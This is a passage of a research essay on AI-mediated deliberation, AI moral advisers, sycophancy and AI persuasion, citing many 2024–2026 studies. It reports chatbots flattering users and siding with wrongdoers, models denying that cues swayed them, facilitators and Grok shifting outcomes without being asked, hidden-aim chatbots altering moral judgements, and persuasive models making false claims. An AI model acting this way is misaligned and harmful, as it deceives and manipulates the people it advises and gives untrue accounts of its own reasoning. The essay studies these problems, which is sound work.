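Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons about a shared question and are willing to change their minds before deciding. Suppose a town can afford either a swimming pool or a library. A poll might show that 55 percent of residents want the pool. In bargaining, the library's supporters might accept the pool in return for a bigger book budget at the local school, without anyone changing their mind. In deliberation, someone might point out that the school has a pool that is empty every evening, and some people who wanted a new pool might then prefer the library. A vote could follow any of these, and would count careless and careful opinions equally.

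The political scientist James Fishkin argues that it is hard to combine deliberation with mass participation and an equal voice for everyone. In citizens' assemblies, randomly chosen residents study and discuss an issue with a fairly equal voice, but the assemblies are expensive and include few people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a public consultation on how to allocate kidneys in the United States. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

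### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known attempt to speed this up is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024). It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works like a mediator who meets each party separately, so the participants never talk to each other directly.

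Suppose five people are considering whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each spends five minutes privately writing down an opinion and the reasons for it. A language model then drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements. A second model uses what each person wrote to predict how that person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best ones. The participants rank these themselves, and each writes a criticism of the winner. The first model drafts revised statements, and the participants rank those too. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one. All this takes about 15 minutes.

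The voting rule matters a great deal. Suppose the predicted rankings of three drafts are as follows.

| Participants | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lower the age now | Try it in local elections | Keep it at 18 |
| 2 | Keep it at 18 | Try it in local elections | Lower the age now |
| 1 | Try it in local elections | Lower the age now | Keep it at 18 |

If only first choices counted, the local trial would come last. But the machine can use the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. Three of the five people prefer the trial to lowering the age now, and three prefer it to keeping the age at 18, so the trial wins. The method also stops nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote. It is good at finding an option a divided group can accept, but it does not measure whether a local trial is a good idea.

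### Agreement and minority views

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six, trained one member of each group to mediate, and promised that person a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The mediators were ordinary members of the public, so professionals might have done better. The machine also wrote longer statements (126 words on average, compared with 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

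Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement on an issue by subtracting the minority's percentage from the majority's. A group of five that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points after the sessions, and in one set of groups the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 percent. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions did not become more united. But opinions also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement won, so having a mediator may matter more than whether the mediator is an AI.

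The statements preserved minority views fairly well. On average, 29 percent of the people in a divided group held the minority position, and an analysis of the wording found that the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29 percent. After the round of criticism, that weight rose to 36 percent. The participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in about 30 percent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

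The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support rose from 60 to 75 percent for reducing the number of people in prison and from 39 to 51 percent for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country. Views on Brexit did not change. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one heard no experts, and the machine does not check facts. If most participants had been wrong about how prison affects reoffending, their common statement could have repeated the mistake.

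### Trials with a right answer

Questions about prison policy have no known correct answer, so these experiments could not show whether the groups decided well. Two later trials used a "hidden profile" task, a puzzle with a correct answer that a group can find only by combining facts known to different members.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, asked 281 groups of five to choose a host city for a sporting event. Each member's own facts favoured Myloria, but all the facts together favoured Eldoron. Some groups had an AI facilitator that asked quiet members to contribute and kept track of the pros and cons. These groups mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups with no facilitator. They chose Eldoron less often, 23 percent of the time compared with 31 percent, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Many groups had the information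 they needed but did not use it. If the AI-facilitated groups had simply added up the pros and cons they mentioned, 63 percent would have chosen Eldoron.

Córdova and colleagues had more success with 138 groups of three, who had to choose the best of three job candidates. Their AI facilitator, which did not know the right answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and argued for an alternative when a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5 percent of groups with the facilitator and 32.6 percent without it. The task was easier in one important way, because the members started with different favourites and had no shared mistake to overcome. A group also counted as correct only if it was unanimous, so some of the gain may come from groups that would otherwise have chosen the right candidate by two votes to one.

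AI can also help before a discussion starts. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian et al., 2026) studied 391 groups of three who discussed American policies such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some participants first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might think. Their groups then had better discussions than groups who had watched an unrelated video (d = 0.31, so about 62 percent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group). Writing answers to similar questions without the chatbot had no clear effect.

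The benefit appeared only in groups whose members initially disagreed. The scores rewarded respect, well-developed reasons and attempts to find agreement, so a polite, well-argued message could score highly even if it was mistaken. The same AI model powered the chatbot and did the scoring, though human checks on a sample of messages supported its scores.

Public consultations already use related tools. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), a consultant's blog post, describes a European product called Dembrane. People record small-group conversations on their phones, and the software identifies the main themes while everyone is still in the room, so participants can correct its interpretation. This is a sensible safeguard, but the post gives no evidence that it leads to better decisions.

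### When a group agrees on the wrong answer

All five members named the same city as the group's choice in about nine out of ten of Alsobay and colleagues' groups. Only about a quarter of all the groups had chosen Eldoron, the correct city, so at least 70 percent of the unanimous groups were wrong. The jury theorem assumes that people make mistakes independently, but these people had all started with facts that pointed towards the same mistake. A mediator that shows everyone the same statement could make their judgements even less independent.

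Agreement can also be unfair to people outside the group. A mediator that is perfectly fair to the two fishing fleets might still help them agree to divide the last of the fish, leaving none for the next generation. Better information might not prevent this, since the captains might already know the consequences. Someone would have to represent the people who were absent, and the mediator would have to give their interests some weight.

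Flechtner (2026) argues in *The Deliberative Deficit* that deliberation on contested questions should aim for "meta-consensus", a shared understanding of how reasons lead to preferences, even if people still disagree about what to do. One way to measure it is to compare every pair of participants. Suppose two residents give nearly the same ratings to the arguments about a new bridge but rank the options in opposite orders. Their preferences do not follow from their stated reasons in the same way, which lowers the group's score. Two residents who disagree about both the arguments and the options do not lower it, because their different views of the arguments can explain their different rankings.

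By this standard, Flechtner says, the Habermas Machine's results are ambiguous. The participants may have reasoned their way to common ground, or the machine may have produced wording that nobody minded. Wording alone does not explain why participants also changed their own positions, but those changes do not show that they understood each other's reasons. Future trials could apply this standard as well as asking whether people like the statement.

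Some researchers also want AI systems to deliberate on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives because people have limited time to read, write and return to a discussion. The evidence so far is discouraging. When Flechtner compared groups of five AI agents with human citizens' assemblies, the AI groups were just as polite and well reasoned, but they started with only about a third of the diversity of views. Even when the agents had detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their meta-consensus scores rose by about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. AI representatives with such similar views may agree easily because they have left out most of what people disagree about.

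### How a mediator can shape the outcome

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, ran two experiments in which 879 people, in groups of three, divided real money among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups agreed closely without them. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, although it did not make their contributions to the discussion more equal.

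The facilitators also affected where the money went. In groups with one of the facilitators, the average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower than in groups without a facilitator. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so other experiments need to confirm the effect. They think it happened because the facilitators kept repeating the splits that participants proposed, which made some unusual proposals seem more reasonable. No one had told the facilitators to favour or oppose any charity.

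A company could also build in a bias, deliberately or by accident. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examined a feature on the social network X that uses the AI model Grok to explain posts. Its explanations of posts about abortion leaned pro-life, and the researchers traced this to one part of the instructions X had given the model. Their simulations suggest that small biases like this can grow as people influence each other.

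Tessler and colleagues checked for a similar problem and found no reliable link between the lean of the Habermas Machine's statements and the direction opinions moved. That is reassuring about the version they tested, but a new model or changed instruction would need a new test. Their 2026 paper suggests showing participants the machine's predictions of how they will rank the drafts, so they can correct errors. Organisers could also give the same opinions to several different mediators and publish all the resulting statements. If one mediator found common ground on a local trial and another on keeping the voting age at 18, the group would know that the choice of mediator had affected the result.

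### From recruited citizens to people in power

Most participants in these trials were paid strangers who lost nothing by changing their minds. A minister who changes position may lose the party's support, and an executive may lose the company money. In the hiring task, members who pooled their facts could earn a bonus, whereas an intelligence officer who shares a secret may lose influence or break the law. An AI facilitator can prompt a quiet person to speak, but it cannot make speaking safe. It also cannot bring out facts that nobody in the room has. Kennedy's advisers did not know about the tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, so they could not have told him about them, however well they deliberated.

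People with a lot at stake may also try to manipulate the process. Because the Habermas Machine's revised statements gave extra weight to minority views, a negotiator could gain by exaggerating an objection. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine relies on sincere opinions, and that it is an open question whether people would take part in good faith with real political stakes. The evidence from workplaces is also mixed. Córdova and colleagues cite an experiment in which professionals from one company developed product ideas. Individuals with AI did about as well as teams, but teams with AI did not do significantly better than teams without it.

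Another route is for ordinary citizens to deliberate and advise those in power. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The county had asked for their help, which should make officials more likely to listen. But Leighninger warns in *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy* (2026) that even excellent processes often produce recommendations that "quietly go nowhere". Using AI could also discourage people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

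Among powerful groups, AI mediation may help most when both sides want an agreement but neither wants to concede first. Two governments could each privately tell an AI mediator what limits on a weapon they would accept, and the mediator could look for terms that suited both. Tessler and colleagues suggest using AI for an early phase of such negotiations and leaving the details of high-stakes agreements to existing methods. The governments would first have to agree on whose AI to use, and would still need inspectors to check that each side kept its promises.

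## Can flawed people build and judge a better moral adviser?

Two governments that wanted an AI mediator would need a way to tell a good one from a bad one, and so would Flora before she relied on an adviser. Savulescu and Persson faced the same difficulty in 2012, when they defended drugs and genetic changes as means of moral enhancement. They called it the bootstrapping problem, because the people who develop and choose moral enhancements will be "the very people who are in need of them".

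They replied that science would keep providing new tools to use alongside moral education, and that the danger was great enough to justify the risk. That is a reason to try, but it doesn't explain how anyone would know whether an attempt had worked.

Human failings can enter at every stage of building and judging an AI adviser. People wrote the text a language model learns from. They choose example answers for it to imitate, rate its replies and decide which values it should follow. Then they judge whether the result is wise enough to use. Dale and Saad write in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that humanity's moral record suggests that fitting AI to human preferences "could just as easily cause catastrophe as prevent it".

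Building a better adviser is a different task from recognising one. People who play chess badly have written programs that beat every grandmaster. They could do this because every game has a definite result, which showed them which version was stronger even though they couldn't find the moves themselves. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* offers a reason to think a better moral adviser could be built too. Humans presumably know some things about philosophy, and whatever allows them to know these things can plausibly be copied. But ethics has no definite result to check an adviser against. An adviser would sometimes disagree with its makers whether it was wiser than them or worse, so the disagreement alone wouldn't tell them which it was.

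### What tests of moral reasoning measure

In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models on two skills a moral assistant needs: turning an abstract value into a rule for a particular situation, and checking whether an action fits that rule. In one case, a doctor called Lucas learns that a terminally ill patient wants help to die. A model might start from the value of sanctity, derive the rule that Lucas should uphold the sanctity of life, and conclude that helping the patient die would break it.

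The best model, Qwen 2.5-32B, scored 62 out of 100. The models were much better at applying rules than deriving them. Three scored more than 95 percent for their reasoning when applying a rule, but none scored much above 80 percent for deriving one. All these models are now badly out of date, and the test left out models that reason at length before answering.

The test also has a bootstrapping problem, because eight people with at least a graduate-level education set its standard. A small AI model trained on their grades marked the other models' reasoning, and it matched the human grades only about 75 percent of the time. A model with better moral judgement than the eight graders could have lost marks for it.

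MoReBench, a more ambitious test, uses checklists that professional philosophers wrote for 1,000 moral dilemmas. Leading models covered only about 60 to 75 percent of the points. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) thought this comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written checklists while the models had written essays, so they asked models to write checklists too. On 100 of the dilemmas, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points. (Newer models have since overtaken all three.) Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 percent of the philosophers' items were too specific to meet MoReBench's own rules. After they had these items rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

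This is good evidence that models can identify which considerations matter in a dilemma, but weaker evidence of judgement, because a complete list of considerations can still lead to a bad decision. Four much smaller and older models captured 81 to 86 percent of the philosophers' points, so the checklist task barely separates strong models from weak ones. The rewriting is also partly circular, because GPT-5.4 classified which items were too specific, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its changes, and AI models then did better on the revised checklist. The changes may have been right, but a person would have to judge that.

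*Position* (2026) reviews such tests and finds that most check whether models reproduce the spread of human values, while few check whether they apply moral principles correctly. On a test of agreement with people, an adviser free of a common prejudice would score lower than one that shared it.

A good adviser should also change its answer when someone corrects it, but not when someone misleads it. Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested this on nine models in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*. They told each model, without giving reasons, that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, and counted how often it switched.

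| Type of question | Wrong answers corrected after a helpful nudge | Right answers abandoned after a misleading nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% |
| Moral, with step-by-step reasoning | 51.0% | 50.7% |
| Moral, with an instruction to judge independently | 17.2% | 16.3% |

The average model's ratio of helpful to harmful changes was 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. Reasoning made the models easier to sway, toward both better and worse answers. Instructing them to judge independently made them harder to sway, but no better at distinguishing helpful changes from harmful ones.

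The moral result is less informative than it looks. Before any nudge, the models gave the benchmark's answer to 50.3 percent of the moral questions, about what random guessing would achieve. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, its "right" answers are no firmer than its "wrong" ones, so a nudge should shift both equally often. The models may not have understood these questions, or the two-option format may have garbled them. The models are also old: GPT-4o, its smaller version, and several from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

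A model's moral verdicts can also depend on details about the user. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, held 12,000 conversations with two small, older models. In each, the user mentioned a profession, discussed some routine work, and then asked how wrong an act was on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for breaking the law varied by 36 points between professions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's varied by 22 points, though its rating for killing hardly changed. The questions were about the act in general, so the user's job was not a good reason for the ratings to differ. A job is sometimes a good reason for different advice, since a judge has duties that a car salesperson does not.

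More recent models, including GPT-5.2, are also easy to sway. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, added short cues to moral choices, such as a user saying which group they would rather save. The cues shifted the models' choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, sometimes in the opposite direction to the cue. When asked about a sample of these opposite shifts, the models identified the cue but denied that it had affected them 78 percent of the time, so asking an adviser whether it is biased is a poor way to find out.

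### Why AI advisers flatter

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers train chatbots on human approval. Raters compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the chatbot until it scores well with the reward model.

Training can turn a slight bias in human raters into a consistent habit in a chatbot. Suppose raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55 percent of the time. A reward model trained on their choices will learn to score flattery slightly higher. A chatbot trained to maximize that score will then flatter every time, rather than 55 percent of the time, unless something else in its training prevents it.

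Ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models. After learning to imitate example answers, but before any training on preference ratings, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they showed after the rating stage. Training on ratings increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. Large commercial models may differ. But if this finding holds more widely, better raters would not be enough, because models also learn flattery from text and examples that people wrote or selected.

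Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how often AI models flatter their users and how the flattery affects them. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum's readers had decided that the writer was at fault, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

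In one experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that researchers had made either flattering or candid. After eight rounds, those who had talked to the flattering one rated themselves about 25 percent more "in the right" and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger, up to 62 and 28 percent, when people read a single reply about an imaginary quarrel. Telling them that a human had written the reply made little difference to the effects.

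In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also reported that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be part of the explanation. Participants rated these replies about 9 percent higher for quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. If a developer had used these participants' ratings to train its next model, the ratings would have trained that model to flatter.

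These experiments recorded what people said they would do, not whether they apologised. They also compared flattery with candour rather than with no advice. Some of the gap may therefore exist because candid replies made people more willing to apologise than they would have been without advice. That would be encouraging, because it would mean an honest adviser can do some good.

In November 2026, newer models were still flattering their users. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,000 quarrels, each told from both sides. In one version of a quarrel, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the other, the mother tells the story. Forum readers had found one side at fault in each quarrel, but DeepSeek's consumer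 app cleared both sides in 43 percent of them, and its version for software developers did so in 82 percent.

The other three models were more sycophantic overall in their consumer apps. Across all the measures, which included softening criticism and accepting the user's version of events, ChatGPT's rate was 82 percent in the app and 64 percent through developer access. Some of this behavior is ordinary tact. But researchers nearly always test the developer versions, so their figures may understate the flattery that most people receive. *SyPS* (2026) adds that neutrally worded tests may also understate it, because real users often sound confident or upset, or ask for reassurance.

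### Ways of checking an adviser

People may need much less than full wisdom to recognise a good adviser. If they needed full wisdom, the bootstrapping problem would have no solution. It is therefore useful to ask how much wisdom any proposed check requires of the people using it.

People can often recognise a mistake they could not have avoided by themselves. Anna assumed that other donors would pay for the children's treatment. She saw her error as soon as the assistant told her that the charity had run out of money, and she needed no theory of ethics to do so. People can also easily spot, without such a theory, that clearing both the teenager and the mother is an error, at least if they see the two answers side by side.

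Consistency alone is not enough, though. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026) describes models that learned from rewards they gave to their own moral arguments, which is the purest form of the bootstrapping problem. The paper found that this training made the models more decisive but also more pliable.

The bigger difficulty is that people are bad at recognising mistakes that favour them. Cheng and colleagues' participants read the flattering answers and preferred them. Grossmann and Kross's finding that people reason more wisely about other people's troubles suggests a remedy. Developers could ask people with no stake in a quarrel, or even the other party to it, to rate the advice. This assumes only that outsiders are fairer than the people involved, which is usually true. It would not catch a prejudice that nearly everyone shares. In a society that accepted slavery, most impartial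 raters would have approved of an adviser that defended it.

Another possible check is agreement between systems from different developers. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) put 100 moral questions to five models from five companies, with and without extra reasoning. Agreement between the models was 0.78 without extra reasoning and 0.79 with it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All five gave the same verdict on 79 questions. Agreement on the other 21 was 0.08, which is low partly because Madur selected them for disagreement. Extra reasoning raised it to 0.23, but that rise could be due to chance.

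The 79 is reassuring only to the extent that the models make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of five models is right about a yes-or-no question 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong only about once in a thousand times. But if they are still right 80 percent of the time and, on one question in ten, all repeat the same mistake from their training text, a unanimous answer is wrong about one time in six. Models that learned from many of the same books and websites are probably closer to the second case. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right, though disagreement is a useful warning that a person should look more closely.

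Track records work well for the parts of advice that someone can check later. An adviser might predict how a friend will take an apology, or how many children a charity will reach with a donation. If its predictions keep coming true, Flora has good reason to trust its facts. Its moral judgement could still be poor. In Kim and Flanigan's experiment, the models that knew more facts were much better at resisting misleading nudges about facts, but no better at resisting them on moral questions. (The doubts about those moral questions apply here too.)

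Moral questions that people have since settled would provide a more relevant record. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1800, when most societies still allowed slavery and a minority of writers attacked it, and see which side the model took after weighing the arguments. The test assumes that slavery is wrong, which is a modest assumption. But a model could pass and still share some prejudice that people have today, and researchers can't test for that prejudice until someone has recognised it.

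Developers can also write down the values they want and invite criticism. The longest such document is probably Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which is 84 pages long and free for anyone to reuse. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it in training to generate practice material and rank the model's responses. The constitution includes a few absolute bans, such as on helping to make biological weapons, but mostly explains principles and the reasons for them.

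The document describes ethics as "an open intellectual domain that we are mutually discovering" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who helped write it, doubts that there is a single correct way to idealize someone's values. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he argues that AI systems will face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them. If he is right, developers cannot rely on a list of approved answers and have to teach AI systems a way of reasoning instead.

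Written values are much easier to challenge than preferences hidden in thousands of ratings, because a critic can point to a sentence and explain what is wrong with it. But someone still has to choose the writers and the critics. Willison (2026) noticed that the 15 outside reviewers listed in the constitution included two Catholic clergymen, which is some diversity but not a cross-section of humanity. Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts because so much of its training text is human. A good document also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a sycophancy rate of 64 percent in Klem and Peters's test of the consumer app.

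Anthropic's main safeguard is to rank safety above ethics when the two conflict. For now, Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight, even when it thinks it has good moral reasons, because its values may be flawed in ways nobody has noticed. This protects people if the model's values are worse than theirs, but it would also let them overrule a model whose values were better.

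## When help with reflection becomes manipulation

Even a developer with good values has to decide how hard an assistant may push those values on users. An assistant that helps Anna see her promise to her brother differently could use the same skill to change her mind for someone else's purposes, and she might not be able to tell the difference.

### Persuasion, coercion, nudging and manipulation

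Manipulation is influence that changes someone's view or choice by getting around their reasoning, often without their knowledge. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) illustrate two related kinds of influence, persuasion and coercion, with a car dealer who wants her sales team to work late in summer. She could persuade them by arguing that shoppers stay out later on long days or by offering overtime pay, or she could coerce them by threatening to fire anyone who goes home. In both cases the staff understand what is happening and why they are staying.

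In their view, manipulation is hidden influence. It exploits a weakness in how someone decides, without the person noticing or being able to find out easily. One of their examples is Uber, which told drivers who were about to log off that they were only $10 away from making $330. The figure was arbitrary, but people dislike stopping just short of a goal.

It is harder to say whether nudges are manipulative. A surgeon who says an operation has a 90 percent survival rate will probably get more patients to agree than one who says it has a 10 percent death rate. Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to present the odds one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) replies that a man on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose.

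Manipulation doesn't require secrecy, since nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are manipulative and easy to see. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition. Some define manipulation as tricking someone into a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention, and others as pressure that falls short of coercion. To judge an AI adviser's influence, it helps to ask whether it works by giving the user good reasons, and whether it would still work if the user knew what the adviser was doing.

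Suppose Flora asks a chatbot for an overview of salmon farming. It describes only the worst farms because its developer wants people to stop eating fish. Everything it tells her is true, and she reasons well from it, but the sample is misleading. This is still manipulation, and it would stop working if she knew how the chatbot had chosen its facts. Every answer leaves something out, but it is wrong to choose facts for their effect and present them as an overview.

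Now suppose the developer has the same aim, but the chatbot gives Flora the best arguments on both sides and answers her objections honestly, without ever mentioning the aim. This seems to count as manipulation if manipulation is hidden influence, but mostly not if it is trickery, since her only mistaken belief is that the chatbot isn't trying to influence what she eats. Hiding the aim wrongs her, because it takes away a reason to check what she hears. But if she later learned of the aim and reread the conversation, she would find nothing missing from the arguments, so her conclusion could still be her own. However, an outsider will rarely be able to tell this chatbot from the one that selects its facts.

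Open advocacy is the easiest case to defend. The students in California who read an article against eating meat could see which side it was on. But an open advocate can still invent facts or make people feel far guiltier than they should.

### How far chatbots shift moral judgements

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Yue Teng and colleagues, tested a chatbot with a hidden aim on 53 young people in Hong Kong. The participants rated how immoral eight acts were on a nine-point scale. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot posed as a neutral partner while trying to lower ratings above five and raise ratings below five. For the other four, a different chatbot made small talk about subjects such as cats and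 dogs.

When the chatbot pushed for stricter judgement, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44. It was 4.67 two weeks later, when 47 of the participants answered again. When the chatbot pushed for leniency, the average fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and then to 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings changed little after the small talk.

The sample was small and young, and the stricter result rests on only 26 people. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues found no such drift immediately after the small talk, so the immediate effect looks real. But by the second week, high ratings had fallen after small talk too, which makes the lasting effect less certain. The neutral chatbot never discussed the acts, so the study can't rule out that five minutes of honest discussion would also have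 moved the ratings.

Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing, and the researchers infer that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. This is weak evidence, because people can know that a salesman wants to sell them a car and still like him and find him convincing. A better test would have been to ask participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do.

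In the first study of *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, each of which stuck to a moral theory. One version reasoned from moral rules, such as never killing an innocent person, and the other favored whatever would produce the best overall result.

The researchers measured the two tendencies separately. In half the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the better outcome, and in the other half it would not. Let I be the share of dilemmas in the first half in which someone rejects the harm, and C the same share for the second half. The utilitarian score is U = C − I, and the rule-based score is D = I/(1 − U). Someone who rejects the harm in 6 of 10 dilemmas where it would produce the better outcome, and in 9 of 10 where it would not, has a U of 0.3 and a D of 0.6/0.7, or about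 0.86. If a chatbot persuades this person to reject the harm in only 3 of the first 10, U doubles to 0.6 while D falls only to 0.75. Under this method, most of the change therefore counts as greater concern for outcomes.

Immediately after the conversations, people who had talked with the rule-based model scored higher on following rules (d = 0.90) and lower on concern for outcomes (d = 0.98) than those who had talked with the utilitarian one. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues see the lasting differences as a sign that people had made the principles their own. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

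In a second study, 274 Americans said how willing they were to vote for 11 policies that the chatbots had never mentioned, including legal abortion, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private guns and the torture of terrorists. The rule-based model made people more inclined to follow rules, and that inclination was associated with less willingness to vote for each policy. The utilitarian model had no such effect. These effects are indirect, estimated from a statistical link between people's moral scores and their policy views, so they are weaker evidence than a difference in support between the groups would be.

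Everyone in the first study talked with an AI, and the second study added a group who answered alone. Neither included a human discussion partner or a chatbot without a moral theory, so it's unclear how much of the shift came from the AI and how much from discussion with anyone who holds a firm view.

The chatbot's advice may sway people regardless of its arguments. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Each person first read a short piece of advice. The figures show how many then thought it right to push.

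| Source named | With reasons? | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

Neither the reasons nor the source made a significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that dilemmas are so unpleasant that people will take any way out. This fits Landes and colleagues' finding that good reasons added nothing to the effect of a recommendation. However, people may take more care over decisions in their own lives, and this experiment had no comparison group that answered without advice.

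AI can also change people's moral judgements by openly disagreeing with them. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) showed 130 people in Japan arguments from ChatGPT against the answers they had just given to two trolley dilemmas. In one dilemma 32 percent reversed their judgement, and in the other 37 percent did. People who had found a dilemma difficult were more likely to switch, but those who trusted AI more were not. In the bridge dilemma, older people with lower scores on cognitive tests were especially likely to switch.

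Some of these people would probably have changed their answers anyway, as people sometimes did in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney experiments, where nobody argued with them. Tamura and colleagues had no group that answered twice without hearing any arguments, and none that heard the same arguments from a person.

### Politics and conspiracy theories

Much larger experiments have tested persuasion about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 issues. The most persuasive models moved opinion by more than ten points on a 100-point scale. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message, and 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. Giving the model information about the user added less than one point.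 The most persuasive instruction was to use plenty of facts and evidence.

Many of those factual claims were wrong. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An honest adviser may therefore be at a disadvantage against one designed only to persuade.

Experiments since 2024 have found that conversations with AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to theories that were still developing. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that the same technology can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

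In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a topic with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for weeks. With some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally.

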